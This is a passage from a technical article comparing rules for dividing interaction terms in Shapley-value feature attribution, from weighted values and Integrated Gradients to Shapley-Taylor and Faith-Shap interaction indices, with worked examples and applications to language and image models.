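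Owen's reading matches how weights translate into orders of arrival. Suppose a hat holds two tickets for feature 1 and one each for features 2 and 3. We draw all four and rank the features by when their last ticket appears. Feature 1 comes last in half of the draws, so on average it receives half of the −6. It comes after feature 2 in two thirds of the draws, so it receives two thirds of the 4. If its weight is very large, feature 1 almost always arrives last, and in the running example it then adds only 1.

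### Any order and any shares

We can also choose the probabilities of the orders directly. This gives a random-order value, in which each member's share of a term is the probability that it arrives last among the term's members. If we put all the probability on the order 2, 1, 3, feature 1 gets the whole pair term and feature 3 gets the whole triple term, so the attributions are (7, 1, −6).

The orders link the shares in different terms. Whenever feature 1 is the last of all three features, it also comes after feature 2, so its share of the triple term can't be larger than its share of the term for {1, 2}. The Harsanyi set removes this link by including every result we can get by choosing, separately for each term, non-negative shares that add up to 1. For 10 features, the weighted Shapley values have 9 free parameters and the Harsanyi set has 4,097.

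Here is how far the attributions in the running example can move:

| Feature | Equal shares | Random-order values | Harsanyi set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 7 | −3 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 to 5 | −5 to 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 to 0 | −6 to 0 |

Feature 1 gets −3 if we give the whole pair term to feature 2 and the whole triple term to feature 1. No order of arrival can give feature 1 this value, because it always adds at least 1. The last two columns differ because of the negative coefficient. Dehez reports that if no interaction term is negative, the weighted values (including the limits as some weights go to zero), the random-order values and the Harsanyi set are the same set.

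All these rules satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom as long as the shares don't change with the game. Those three axioms therefore don't determine even the signs of two attributions in a model with three features.

### Shares in proportion to stand-alone worth

Taking the weights from the game avoids having to choose them by hand. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) splits each term in proportion to what its members are worth alone. Its application is a group of peasants who pool plots of different sizes and work the land together. If peasant i owns a_i of the total area L, the rule gives that peasant a_i/L of the whole output. Fixed weights could give the same shares, but someone would have to change them whenever one peasant bought a field from another.

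Since the weights depend on v, the rule is not linear. It also requires the stand-alone worths to be nonzero and to have the same sign. The running example breaks this condition, because features 1, 2 and 3 alone add 3, 1 and 0 to the baseline. Applying the formula anyway gives attributions of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so feature 3 gets nothing even though deleting it changes the output by 6. In an AND game, every feature is worth 0 alone, so the formula divides zero by zero.

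Proportional sharing has a different problem when the stand-alone worths have mixed signs. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features change the output by 10 and −9 alone and by 15 together. The stand-alone worths sum to only 1, so proportional sharing gives the features 150 and −135. No field in a land economy has negative worth, but features often push a prediction in opposite directions, so this rule seems a poor fit for feature attribution.

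### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom, but not efficiency. It is the unweighted average of feature i's marginal contributions over all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other features. This is equivalent to including each other feature independently with probability 1/2.

In the game m(T)u_T, a member of T changes the value only if the other |T| − 1 members are all present. This happens in a fraction 1/2^(|T|−1) of the coalitions, so each member gets

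m(T) / 2^(|T|−1)

For single features and pairs, this rule gives the same shares as the Shapley value. For a triple term, each feature gets a quarter instead of a third, and the remaining quarter is unassigned. For a term with 10 features, the features together get 10/512 of it, about 2%.

The running example gives 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 for feature 1, 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 for feature 2 and −1.5 for feature 3. These add up to 3.5 instead of 2. We could multiply them all by 2/3.5 to restore the total, but the factor depends on the game, so the rule would no longer be linear. Rescaling would also set every attribution to zero whenever the input and the baseline have the same output.

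The Banzhaf value suits someone who wants to know a feature's average effect across coalitions and doesn't need the features' values to sum to the total.

### A cheaper rule that agrees up to pairs

*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) shows that if we keep efficiency, symmetry and linearity but give up the null player axiom, only one choice is left for each order of term. For terms of order a, we choose a fraction ε_a, which can be negative or larger than 1. The rule divides 1 − ε_a of each term equally among its members and the remaining ε_a equally among all n features. There are n − 1 fractions to choose, because the term of order n already includes every feature. If they are all zero, we get the Shapley value. Any other choice gives features a share of terms they don't belong to.

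This helps to explain ESENSC, a rule that Hiraki and colleagues propose because it takes little computation. It starts from the midpoint between what a feature adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last, the shortcut that fails once there are triple terms. In the running example, the midpoints are 2, 0 and −3. Their sum is −1, which is 3 less than the total of 2. ESENSC divides this shortfall equally, adding 1 to each midpoint, which gives (3, 1, −2), the same as the Shapley values.

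With more features, the correction is no longer exact. Suppose we add the term 5x_4 to the running example, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 for feature 4:

| Feature | Midpoint | ESENSC | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.25 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Feature 4 does not interact with any other feature, but it gets 0.75 of the correction for the triple term. In Feys's notation, ε_3 is −1/2 here.

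If ESENSC corrected all features equally, null players would receive part of the correction too. Hiraki and colleagues therefore leave out every feature that changes nothing whether it arrives first or last. This restores the null player axiom but makes the rule nonlinear. Applied to the triple term alone, ESENSC gives −2 to each of its three members and 0 to feature 4, and applied to 5u_{4} alone, it gives 5 to feature 4. When both terms are in the same model, however, feature 4 gets 5.75 instead of 5. Since ESENSC satisfies the other three axioms and is not the Shapley value, the uniqueness theorem implies that it cannot be linear.

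The advantage of ESENSC is that it needs the values of only 2n + 2 coalitions for n features. With 20 features, that is 42 coalitions instead of more than a million. Hiraki and colleagues tested it on California house prices, with a neural network and with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its results were close to the exact Shapley values, closer than those of many of the approximation methods they compared it with. They could only check this for up to 16 features, some of which were random noise they had added, because the exact values take too long to compute beyond that.

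The ESENSC paper acknowledges that the method can miss interactions that appear only in coalitions of intermediate size. In the game 6z_1z_3 − 6z_1z_2z_3, the Shapley values are 1, −2 and 1, but ESENSC gives all three features zero.

Hiraki and colleagues also prove that for four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms. One axiom limits the number of coalition values to 2n + 2, and another requires equal shares for pair terms in models with no interactions among three or more features. ESENSC therefore gives no independent reason to share interactions equally or unequally.

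### The objection from exponents

The rules so far use only the coalition values and perhaps some weights. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn raise a more serious objection to equal shares with the function x_1^100 x_2. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half of the output, but at an input of (2, 2), a 1% fall in x_1 lowers the output by about 63%, while a 1% fall in x_2 lowers it by 1%.

The objection is strong because another established method does see the difference. Integrated Gradients moves all features from the baseline to the input along a straight line and credits each feature with the change that its own movement produces:

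IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) ∫_0^1 ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Suppose f is a monomial, x_1^k_1 × … × x_n^k_n, the baseline is zero, and the exponents add up to K. The derivative of f with respect to x_i is k_i f/x_i. At the point tx on the line, f has the value t^K f(x) and feature i has the value tx_i, so the derivative there is k_i t^(K−1) f(x)/x_i. Multiplying by x_i and integrating over t gives

IG_i = k_i f(x) ∫_0^1 t^(K−1) dt = (k_i / K) f(x)

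Each feature's share is thus proportional to its exponent. For x_1^100 x_2, feature 1 gets 100/101 of the output and feature 2 gets 1/101.

This rule for monomials determines the whole method on analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only linear method that follows this rule and meets a continuity condition. The condition requires that, as Taylor approximations of a function improve, their attributions approach those for the function itself.

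In the running example, every exponent is 1, so a term with |T| features gives each of them 1/|T| of its value, just as the Shapley value does. For example, the model's derivative with respect to x_1 is 3 + 4x_2 − 6x_2x_3, which is 3 + 4t − 6t² on the line, and the integral is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The two methods agree for any model that contains no powers or other nonlinear functions of single features, whatever the baseline.

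When the baseline is not zero, the split depends on the exponents of the features' distances from the baseline. For x_1²x_2 with a baseline of (1, 0) and an input of (2, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 5/3 to feature 1 and 7/3 to feature 2. Feature 2 gets more, although feature 1 has the larger exponent in the formula, because part of the output no longer depends on feature 1 moving from its baseline.

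#### What the finer split requires

The Shapley value splits an interaction term equally between two features because it compares only endpoints, and returning either feature to its baseline removes the whole term. A finer split requires the values between the endpoints and a path through them.

The result depends heavily on the path. If one feature moves before the other, the output stays at zero until the second one moves, so the second gets everything. Averaging the paths for the two orders gives the Shapley value, which is half for each feature. The straight line gives 100/101 to x_1 and 1/101 to x_2, but the path x_1 = 2s, x_2 = 2s^100, with s going from 0 to 1, also gives each feature half.

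The straight path used by Integrated Gradients isn't a neutral choice, because whether a path is straight depends on how we measure the features. Suppose the cost of tiling a square floor is side² × price. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 of the cost to the side and 1/3 to the price. If the dataset records the area instead of the side, the same cost is area × price, and each feature gets half. The Shapley value gives half to each in both cases, because it uses only the costs when each feature is at its baseline or its actual value.

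Integrated Gradients needs intermediate feature values, but some features, such as whether a patient carries a gene variant, have none. It also needs derivatives along the path, so it is undefined for max(x_1, x_2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note.

Integrated Gradients is therefore the better choice if the features can take the intermediate values and the scale on which they move has a clear meaning, as when a dose rises steadily over time. Without a meaningful scale, it replaces an equal split with one that depends on the units.

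### Reopening the interaction on a grid

A rule can also keep the Möbius coefficients and use the intermediate values only to divide them. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) does this for counterfactual explanations, which compare an input with a changed version that gets a different result. For example, a rejected loan application might be compared with a changed version that the model would accept.

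Another rule divides the move from baseline to input of each feature in a term T into the same number of equal steps. At every point of the grid these steps form, it computes how much of the interaction has appeared so far, using the alternating sum for m(T) with the features' values at that point in place of their final values. It then treats the steps as the players of a new game and gives each feature the sum of its steps' Shapley values. The shares still add up to m(T).

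If m = 1, each feature is a single player and the shares are equal. As m grows, the result approaches Integrated Gradients applied to the interaction alone. For x_1x_2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), two steps per feature give six equally likely sequences of moves, and feature 1 gets 5/12 on average. With m steps per feature, its share is 1/3 + 1/(6m), which falls from 1/2 towards 1/3, its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

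Grouping the sets of steps by how far each feature has moved keeps the computation manageable. A triple term with 10 steps per feature has more than a billion sets of steps but only 1,331 grid points.

Belahcen and Mussard compared equal shares with the grid on several datasets. The grid changed the ranking of the features in 17 of 138 loan applications. For one applicant, the joint term of the checking account and the credit history was about 0.132. Equal shares give each feature 0.066, while the grid gives 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to the credit history.

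In a model of heart disease, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a reading from an exercise test have a joint term of 0.0103. Equal shares give each feature 0.0034, while the grid gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077. Belahcen and Mussard call cholesterol's positive share under the equal split a sign error. That seems too strong, because no division is known to be correct. The negative share means the interaction tends to shrink as cholesterol rises along the path, even though the complete interaction is positive. The result is also outside the Harsanyi set, whose shares can't be negative.

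They also tested which pixels to change first to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. With the grid, the probability of a 7 reached 0.5 after four pixels, compared with five for equal shares. With both methods, it reached 0.9 after six. The test used a single pair of images, so it is weak evidence that the finer division makes much practical difference.

The stated motivation for the method is that a feature deserves more credit if it enables an interaction early on the path, but the formula does not always give it more. Suppose the interaction grows as (2t_1 − t_1²)t_2, where t_1 and t_2 are the fractions of their full change that the two features have completed. Feature 1 acts early, since it has three quarters of its effect when it is only halfway, but in the limit it gets 1/3 of the credit and feature 2 gets 2/3. This happens because, on the straight line, most of feature 1's effect comes while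 t_2 is still small.

Categorical features have no intermediate values, so we have to invent them. Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the model's outputs for the two categories. If we do this for both features in a pair, the interaction grows as t_1t_2, and the two features get equal shares for every m.

### Shares that follow a hierarchy

So far, any set of features could form a coalition. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) extends the Shapley value to cases where only some coalitions exist and each is built from particular smaller ones. The paper describes this hierarchy as a directed acyclic multigraph, a network of nodes joined by one-way arrows, in which no path leads back to its starting node and several arrows can connect the same two nodes. The nodes without incoming arrows are the single players, and the others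 represent coalitions.

Each node's coefficient is its value minus the coefficients of all the nodes that lead to it. A player's share of that coefficient is the number of paths from the player to the node, divided by the number of paths from all players to the node. In the ordinary game, where every coalition exists, a path to a coalition T adds one member at a time. Each member of T starts (|T| − 1)! such paths, so the shares are equal.

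Now remove the coalition {1, 3} from the running example, as if features 1 and 3 could only work together through feature 2. The coefficients of the remaining nodes stay the same, but the paths to {1, 2, 3} change:

| Feature | Paths to {1, 2, 3} | Share of the −6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, through {1, 2} | 1/4 | 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| 2 | 2, through {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 |
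| 3 | 1, through {2, 3} | 1/4 | −1.5 |

Three axioms uniquely determine this rule. The first is linearity. Under the second, removing a node whose coefficient is zero must leave the attributions unchanged, provided that extra arrows replace the paths through it. Under the third, if no nodes lie between the players and the final coalitions, each coefficient is split in proportion to the number of arrows.

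The table is consistent with the second axiom, even though {1, 3} has a coefficient of zero in the original game. If we remove {1, 3} as the axiom requires, the extra arrows preserve its paths and the shares stay equal. In the table, {1, 3} was never part of the hierarchy, so its paths do not count. The shares therefore depend on whether {1, 3} is impossible or merely adds nothing, and we can't tell which from the values of the other coalitions. A removal rule normally gives a value to every set of features, so someone has to supply the hierarchy from outside the model.

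Forré and Jansma also allow players to start with different strengths, which is useful when one player stands for several features. Suppose a dataset stores a person's region in three columns and their age in one, and an interaction term involves all four columns. If region and age are equal players, each gets half of the term. If each player's strength is its number of columns, region gets 3/4, the same total its three columns would get as separate players. Whether that is better depends on whether the three columns hold three pieces of information or one piece in an awkward format.

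### When are unequal shares justified?

Knowing the order of events can justify unequal shares if the question is about a particular step. In the earlier medical example, a drug and a gene variant together add 12 points to a patient's risk score. The patient was born with the variant and started the drug later, so if we ask what the prescription added, the answer is all 12 points. A random-order value that always puts the variant first gives this result.

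But causal order is not enough to answer every question. To explain why this patient has a higher score than other patients on the drug, we would point to the variant, which came first. Judging responsibility requires still more information. It matters, for example, whether a doctor knew about the variant or could not have known, even though the function and the order of events are the same in both cases.

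A causal order can also affect terms it was not meant to affect. In the running example, suppose we know only that feature 1 comes before feature 3, and we average over the three orders that respect this. The attributions become 4.33, 1.67 and −4. Feature 1's share of the term for {1, 2} falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although we know nothing about the order of features 1 and 2. If the causal knowledge concerns how features influence one another, it may be better to put it into the removal rule, as *Causal Shapley Values* does. We can still divide the resulting terms equally.

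Dehez describes weights as a way to cover asymmetries that the game does not include. When companies share a cost, they can negotiate the weights or agree on something measurable, such as their size. Features can't negotiate, so the analyst has to choose the weights and may have an interest in the result. Suppose an applicant's postcode and income jointly lower a credit score by 12 points. Equal shares give the postcode −6. A lender who sets the weights to 1 for postcode and 5 for income can report −2 for the postcode without changing the model, the baseline or any coalition value.

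Equal weights are also a choice, but they leave the lender nothing to adjust at this step. Anyone who uses other weights should fix them before seeing the attributions, explain where the weights come from, and publish the large interaction terms so that readers who disagree with the weights can divide the terms differently.

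## Reporting interactions for groups instead of splitting them

The rules so far give each feature one number, so they have to divide every interaction term among its members. An interaction index also gives numbers to groups of features, so it can keep some terms whole. In the running example, it could report the interaction term of 4 for features 1 and 2 as a score for the pair {1, 2} instead of dividing it between them.

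The order k of an index is the size of the largest group that gets a score. Order 1 gives ordinary attributions, and order 2 adds a score for every pair. Terms with more than k members must still be allocated to the scored groups, and the indices differ in how they do this.

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, prove that any linear rule for scoring groups is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, so we can describe a rule by the weight it gives each coefficient in each group's score. If the rule is also symmetric, the weight of m(T) in the score of S depends only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap.

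### Three ways to treat a single term

The Shapley interaction index treats a group S as one player, which arrives in random order with the remaining features. The index is the expected joint effect of S, given the features that arrived before it. This joint effect, called the discrete derivative, is the alternating sum for m(S) with those earlier features added to every coalition.

In the unanimity game u_T, a group S inside T has a joint effect of 1 if the other |T| − |S| members of T are already there, and 0 otherwise. The fused player arrives after all of them with probability 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), so

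I(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose a different rule. Every group with fewer than k members gets its own Möbius coefficient and nothing else. A term with k or more members goes entirely to the k members that arrive last. Every subset of k members is equally likely to be last, so a group S of size k gets

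ST(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / C(|T|, k)

where C(|T|, k) is the number of ways to choose k members of T.

Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, treats the scores as the coefficients of a polynomial in the presence variables, with no term larger than k. It chooses the polynomial that comes closest to v. The polynomial must match v exactly at the empty coalition and the full set, and it minimises the weighted sum of squared errors at all other coalitions. A coalition of s features has the weight

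(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

With k = 1, the best polynomial has the Shapley values as its coefficients. For any k, the solution is

F(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × C(k, |S|) × Σ_T C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) × m(T)

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain S and have more than k members. At order 2, this becomes much simpler. A term with t ≥ 2 members gives 6/(t(t + 1)) of its value to each pair inside it and −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) to each single member.

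Here is what one term with a coefficient of 1 contributes at order 2:

| Size of the term | Each pair, Shapley interaction index | Each pair, Shapley-Taylor | Each pair, Faith-Shap | Each feature, Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/45 | 3/55 | −8/55 |

Shapley-Taylor gives nothing from these terms to single features, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives each member its usual equal share.

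### The running example at order two

The only term with more than two members is −6u_{1,2,3}. It adds −3 to every pair's score under the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, and −2 under Shapley-Taylor. The score for {1, 2} also includes that pair's own coefficient, 4. Faith-Shap also adds −1/6 of the −6, which is 1, to each single feature's score.

| Group | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
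|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {3} | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| {2, 3} | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The papers define the pair scores as weighted averages of joint effects, so we can check these numbers. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 4 without feature 3 and −2 with it. For each of the other pairs, it is 0 without the third feature and −6 with it. With three features, the published formulas for the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both weight the two cases by 1/2, which gives 1 for features 1 and 2 and −3 for each of the other pairs. Shapley-Taylor weights them by 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 2 for features 1 and 2 and −2 for each of the other pairs.

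We can check the single-feature scores of Faith-Shap by adding up the scores inside each coalition and comparing the result with v:

| Coalition | v(S) | Shapley-Taylor polynomial | Faith-Shap polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1} | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| {2} | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 4 |

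No polynomial of order 2 can fit all eight values, because its coefficient for {1, 2, 3} is zero and v's is −6. The errors, taken with the alternating signs of the closed form, must therefore add up to −6. With three features, the six coalitions between the empty and the full set have equal weights, so spreading the −6 evenly over them gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Faith-Shap is off by 1 at each of the six, so its squared errors sum to 6. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but off by 2 for every pair, so its squared errors sum to 12.

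### Where each index looks

The multilinear extension shows what separates the three indices. Suppose that feature 3 is present with probability x. The expected joint effect of features 1 and 2 is then 4 − 6x, which falls from 4 at the baseline to −2 at the actual input. Each index averages this over x, but with different weights:

| Index | Weight on x for a pair | Average of 4 − 6x |
|---|---|---|
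| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 2(1 − x) | 2 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6x(1 − x) | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to coalitions near the baseline, and Faith-Shap gives more to those of medium size. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap agree on this three-member term because the average of x is 1/2 for both. A four-member term involves x², whose average is 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index and 3/10 for Faith-Shap, so the two indices differ on larger terms.

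The choice of index matters even when it doesn't change the sign. Features 1 and 2 are mildly complementary under all three indices, although each makes the other less valuable at the actual input. Like single-feature attributions, a pair score can hide opposite effects that partly cancel.

### Totals

The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley interaction index does not preserve this total, because its single-feature scores already add up to it before the pair scores are included. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that, for a product of n features, the index's pair scores add up to n/2, although v(N) − v(∅) is only 1.

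SHAP's interaction values fix this by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley values of both members. In the running example, feature 1 becomes 3 − (1 − 3)/2 = 4, and features 2 and 3 become 2 and 1. These equal the Faith-Shap scores, but the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when no term has more than three members. A four-member term lowers each member's single score by 1/4 of the term's value under SHAP's method and by 1/5 under Faith-Shap.

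Dhamdhere and colleagues use the model x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + cx_1x_2x_3 at (1, 1, 1) to object to the subtraction. One would expect a main effect of 1 for each feature, and Shapley-Taylor gives that, plus c/3 for each pair. Subtracting half of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the scores would not add up to 3 + c.) For c above 6, the main effect is negative, although each feature alone raises the output. The objection is fair if "main effect" means the effect of a feature alone. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same scores here.

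If we raise the order to n, no term has to be split. Shapley-Taylor then gives every group its own coefficient by definition. Faith-Shap does too, because only one polynomial of order n fits v exactly. In the running example, both return 3, 1, 0, 4, 0, 0 and −6 at order 3. The Shapley interaction index does not depend on the order, so {1, 2} still scores 1, and including the score of −6 for {1, 2, 3} brings the total to −9.

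### The axioms behind the choice

Linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency all extend to groups. At order 1, only the Shapley value satisfies all four, but at higher orders both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do. Getting a unique index there means adding a requirement or replacing one of the four.

The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency in favour of a recursive axiom, so its scores need not add up to the total value. The axiom requires the score for features 1 and 2 to equal the change in feature 1's Shapley value when feature 2 goes from always absent to always present. This is a natural definition of how one feature affects another. In the running example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 3 in the game without feature 2 and 4 in the game where feature 2 is always present, so the score is 1.

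Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom, under which a term contributes nothing to any smaller group with fewer than k members. Faith-Shap instead requires the scores to be the best fit to v under some positive weighting of the coalitions. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index of this kind satisfies the four Shapley axioms.

They consider both of the other added axioms less natural than their own and illustrate the problem with 11 people who work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group produces 1 unit per person, minus p for every pair, because some pairs don't get along. With p = 0.1, the scores at order 2 are:

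| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |

The Faith-Shap scores are close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the game. Shapley-Taylor gives each person a score of zero because people achieve nothing alone, and efficiency then requires the 55 pair scores to add up to the whole output of 5.5. A reader of these scores would conclude that people help each other, when in any group of two or more an extra pair reduces output.

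Dhamdhere and colleagues use the majority game, an example that favours Shapley-Taylor. With three features, the game is worth 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, which fits the idea that no feature can achieve anything alone. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call unexpected. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each feature 1/3, so its best approximation of order 2 has no interactions. The zero is the average of a pair's two joint effects, which are 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present.

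Each of these examples suits the index of the people who chose it, so the definitions are a better guide. Shapley-Taylor makes sense if the baseline has a clear meaning and we want main effects measured from it. Faith-Shap is the better choice if we want a short formula that predicts the model's output for many coalitions, because it minimises the error in those predictions. The Shapley interaction index is enough to tell whether two features tend to help or hinder each other, as long as we don't add up its scores.

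### Synergy and importance

A high score for a pair means its members have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, but the pair need not be important. Kępczyński and Skibski show this with a four-player example in which A and B together produce one unit and C and D together produce another. The Shapley interaction index gives 1 to {A, B} and 0 to {A, C}. Yet removing A and C loses both units, while removing A and B loses only one.

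Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, adds up m(T)/|T| over all sets T that share at least one member with the group. It gives 1/2 to {A, B} and 1 to {A, C}. In the running example, it gives 4 to {1, 2}, 3 to {1, 3} and 1 to {2, 3}, although the last two pairs have negative interactions under all three indices.

The appropriate null player axiom also depends on the score's purpose. Adding a null player to a group leaves its Union Shapley value unchanged, because removing that player along with the group has no further effect. The group's interaction score becomes zero, because a null player doesn't interact with any other player. Someone choosing a group of features to delete needs a score like the Union Shapley value, and someone studying how features combine needs an interaction score.

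### The burden on the reader

Group scores hide less than single-feature attributions, but there are many more of them:

| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | more than 10^15 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that a higher order mixes fewer large terms into the scores but makes the explanation longer. Even at order 2, a 50-word sentence probably has too many scores to read, so in practice people look only at the largest few or average the scores over many inputs.

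A score can also change when the order does. In the running example, as the order goes from 1 to 2 to 3, Faith-Shap gives feature 1 the scores 3, 4 and 3, and feature 3 the scores −2, 1 and 0. Under Shapley-Taylor, raising the order from 2 to 3 changes the pair scores from 2, −2 and −2 to 4, 0 and 0. The order belongs next to every score because readers can't interpret the score without it.

### Group scores on real models

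Text is a good test case because we often know which words should interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a sentiment classifier for film reviews. In a review that said fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the interaction from the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the output. Tsai and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied Faith-Shap to film reviews classified by the language model BERT. The words "never" and "forgot" both had negative scores, but the pair scored 0.818, the largest score in a review that the model correctly rated as positive.

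Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for such patterns in many sentences from Wikipedia. They compared BERT, which fills in missing words, with GPT-2, which predicts the next word. They replaced two tokens (words or parts of words) with padding, separately and together, and measured how much the joint effect on the prediction differed from the sum of the separate effects. A later version of the paper appeared as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025).

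In both models, tokens interacted less the further apart they were. At a given distance, tokens with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more, especially in BERT. Tokens in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", interacted more than average at all distances in BERT, but only at longer distances in GPT-2. The same study found that a speech recognition model combined neighbouring sounds more strongly at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants, which agrees with what phonologists know about vowels.

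These results are plausible, but the score that the study calls the Shapley-Taylor index is not the full index. It measures the joint effect only once, with all other tokens present, and divides the size of that effect by the size of the full output. For features 1 and 2 in the running example, this gives |−2|/4 = 0.5. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether words reinforce each other or repeat the same information.

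*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared interactions with a model's attention weights, which control how information flows between tokens, and found only weak and inconsistent correlations on selected sentences. The analysis was preliminary, but it is a reason not to use attention weights as a quicker substitute for computing interactions.

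*MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley interaction index to models that combine images and text. It scores every pair of an image patch and a text token, so a positive score can show that a word and a region support an answer together. Its formula, like the one for SHAP's interaction values, has an extra factor of 1/2, so the pairs in the running example would score 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. Scores from different tools are directly comparable only if both include this factor or both omit it.

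#### Groups of pixels

An image has too many pixels to score every group of them. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) first searches for promising groups and then scores only those. The search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution in a region of the image. It adds pixels that interact strongly with this one, as measured by the second derivatives of the model's output, then pixels that interact strongly with those, until the group is large enough. The method uses five groups per image, each with at most 2,000 pixels for ImageNet (everyday photographs) and 3,000 for CUB (bird photographs).

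Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method with four networks on both collections, using 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. A larger fall counted as a more faithful explanation. H-Sets did best in all eight combinations of network and collection. With VGG16 on ImageNet, for example, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.32 for MoXI, a method based on Shapley interactions between patches, and 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. H-Sets also concentrated its scores on fewer pixels than MoXI in six of the eight combinations.

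However, much of the advantage comes from the starting pixel. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose it at random within each region, the faithfulness scores on CUB fell below those of plain Integrated Gradients for three of the four networks:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | H-Sets, random start | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
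| MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On ImageNet, random starts still beat Integrated Gradients for two networks, so the interactions seem to help. However, they work best as a supplement to a good single-feature attribution.

The scores are also further from Möbius coefficients than the paper suggests. It presents them as estimates of Harsanyi dividends and gives the correct formula with alternating signs, but its formula for the scores adds up the values of random subsets without the signs. Each subset's value comes from the absolute size of the model's slope, so a group's score can never be negative, even when two regions carry the same information and their dividend would be negative. The test doesn't detect this problem because it measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model, not whether they interact.

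## Exact computation for models with known structure

The closed formula gives the Shapley values once we have the Möbius coefficients, but for an arbitrary game it doesn't reduce the computation needed. In the original Shapley formula, every coalition value has a nonzero weight in φ_i, positive if the coalition contains feature i and negative if it does not. If even one value is missing, φ_i could therefore be any number. Unless we know something about the game in advance, an exact method needs all 2^n values, whichever formula we use.

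If a model takes a millisecond per input, collecting the values for one baseline takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and more than 12 days with 30 features.

### The fast Möbius transform

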